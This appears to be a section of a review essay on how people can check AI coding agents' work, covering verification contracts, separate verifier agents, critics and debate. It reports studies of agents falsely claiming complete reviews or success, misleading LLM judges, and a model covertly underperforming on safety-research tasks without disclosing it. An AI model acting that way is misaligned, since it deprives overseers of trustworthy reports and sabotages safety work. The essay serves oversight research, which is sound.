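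Agents also overstate how thoroughly they have reviewed something. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested twelve models on five tasks that required reading a set of files, such as a security audit of a billing service. All the files fitted within the models' limits, but agents skipped at least one file in 68% of runs, even though a file counted as read if the agent had seen just one line that appeared only there. In 53% of these incomplete runs the agent claimed a complete review, and in another 27% it didn't mention the gap, although the instructions asked it to describe what it had covered. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

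An agent's false claims of success can also mislead a language model that checks its log. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that such judges treat a confident closing message as evidence that the work is done. On AppWorld, a set of tasks involving everyday apps, 76% of failures by agents that signal completion came with a false claim of success. A high figure is unsurprising, because an agent that had noticed the failure would usually have kept working.

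Most of these false claims could be honest mistakes. But OpenAI reported in November 2026 (*Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*) that GPT-6 Astra did worse on coding tasks framed as safety research than on matched tasks framed as capabilities research, and that the model did not disclose this.

Software can catch many false reports by comparing them with the log. A detector that Yang and colleagues built to do this scored 93% on macro-F1, a standard accuracy measure, about 13 points higher than the same model given a one-line instruction. But a report can match the log even when the program it describes is wrong.

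### Why the supervisor inherits the agent's errors

Suppose an agent misreads the car-park request, so that its program and its test both put the charge for 150 minutes at 2 euros instead of 4. The agent then reports in its summary that the fee follows the request and that all tests pass. It could have written the same summary if it had understood the request, so a supervisor who sees only the summary and the test result can't tell the two cases apart.

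Bayes' rule makes this precise:

odds of an error after seeing the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | error) / P(evidence | no error).

If the evidence is equally likely with and without an error, the last factor is 1 and the odds don't change. In BOBA-Bench, a passing test run lowered the chance of a new mistake from 8.6% to 8.3%, which corresponds to a factor of about 0.96. The agent's stated confidence is also a poor guide to which programs are wrong.

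The supervisor needs evidence that does not depend on the agent's reading of the request. More reports from the agent don't help if they all come from that same reading. In the car-park case, working out the charge for 150 minutes from the original request and comparing it with the program's answer would be enough. Someone who opened the test file and thought about the 2 euros could also notice the mistake, but only by going back to the request.

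### Contracts that a person approves

*Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026) proposes putting that effort at the start of the project. Before any code exists, a person approves a "verification contract", which lists what the builder must demonstrate before release. If users may read only their own documents, the contract might require the program to reject expired login tokens and the tests to catch every fault deliberately inserted into the access checks. The contract also lists open questions, such as whether an administrator may read everything.

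A separate agent, the verifier, writes tests from the specification and the contract before it sees the program. It then studies the code and adds more tests. The builder sees only examples of inputs on which the program fails, not the tests themselves, because agents can learn to satisfy tests instead of the request. The final report lists what the verifier could not check, and a person decides whether to release the program.

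Contracts are attractive because they grow with the number of requirements instead of the amount of code. A contract for the car park could include the line "150 minutes cost 4 euros", which a customer can check without knowing how to program. But someone has to think of including a stay that ends partway through an hour.

Sion and April measured whether a separate verifier finds more faults than the builder's own tests. They gave the verifiers the specification directly and did not test the contracts. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each of three small services five times. The researchers had prepared 46 versions of these services, each with one small fault that the basic tests missed.

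The builder's own tests detected 85% of the faults. A second copy of Sonnet 5.5, with no access to the builder's conversation, detected 95%. GPT-5.5 in the same role detected 85%, no more than the builder's tests. This result fits the evidence that different models often share errors, but it doesn't show that using different models is useless, because only one model from another company was tested.

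The verifiers that started from the specification raised at least one open question in 91% of runs. Some of these questions concerned ambiguities that the researchers had left in on purpose. None of the verifiers asked whether an administrator may read all documents, which is the open question in the paper's sample contract. The person who approves the contract is not told about ambiguities that the verifier misses.

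Letting the tests decide automatically whether to release a program worked badly. The second Sonnet copy's tests blocked a correct program in 14 of 15 cases. Much of this came from a bug in the researchers' test software, but even after they fixed it, the tests blocked 8 of 15, because one wrong test is enough to stop a release. All the builder's programs were correct, so the experiment can't show how often the tests would block an incorrect one.

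### Are separate checkers worth having?

A second agent did far better in this experiment, at 95%, than in BOBA-Bench, where its verdicts were near random. Most of the planted faults here were easy enough for the builder's own tests to find, while the wrong programs in BOBA-Bench had already passed their authors' checks. The services also had precise specifications, and a fault counted as detected if a single valid test failed, whereas the BOBA-Bench reviewers had to decide whether a whole implementation was right. A separate checker therefore seems most useful when it writes tests from a clear specification, and much less useful when it judges finished code. The testers in the finite-element experiments by Hamdi and colleagues also did fairly well, and they too worked from explicit instructions.

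The team behind Claude Code also uses agents to check agents' code. *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) reports that Claude writes and reviews about 90% of the team's code. It recommends property tests, differential tests and, above all, end-to-end tests, which operate the running product as a user would, for example by putting an item in a shopping cart and paying for it.

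Differential tests against the system being replaced come closest to an outside oracle, because the old system's behaviour doesn't depend on how the agent reads the task. They suit migrations, where the behaviour is supposed to stay the same. End-to-end tests can expose a feature that fails even though its parts pass their own tests. But if an agent writes the end-to-end tests, it also decides what the user should see, and it could expect a charge of 2 euros in those tests too.

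Osmani cites an internal test on producing structured files, in which a separate grader with a rubric raised success by up to 10 points. The article is good evidence of how one team works, but its evidence that the method works well is weak, partly because Anthropic sells Claude Code and the article does not report how many faults get through the team's checks.

### Critics and debate

A critic is a model that looks for faults and explains them, leaving the decision to someone else. A specific objection is often easier to check than a simple verdict. For example, someone who could not have found the error alone can quickly confirm that "the program charges 2 euros for 150 minutes, but a second paid hour has started."

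For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to critique code. The critic found more bugs than paid human reviewers did, and on naturally occurring errors, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. It also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with the critic found about as many real bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones. The programs were short and written by much weaker models than today's.

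The verifier that Deng and colleagues trained applies the same principle more strictly, because it learned to support its objections with an input on which the program fails. In training, a reference solution confirmed each failure. Without a reference solution, a person would have to decide whether the program's output on that input was wrong.

Debate adds a second model that defends the program against the critic. The two argue before a judge, who may know less than either. In the car-park case, the critic would point to the charge for 150 minutes, and the defender would reply that only one paid hour was complete. The judge would then only have to decide whether the request counts started or completed hours, which is clear from the words "each started hour".

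In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested debate on questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. For language model judges, the figures were 76% and 48%. The debaters could quote from the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine, so the judges had some reliable evidence. Test results from a real run could provide similar evidence about a program, but they would not settle what an unclear request meant.

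Both methods also depend on someone raising the right objection. In Khan's experiment, the researchers assigned the two debaters opposite answers, so they were certain to disagree. A critic reviewing a program first has to find something to dispute. If it reads "each started hour" as the program's author did, it won't object to the 2-euro charge, and the judge will never hear about the problem.
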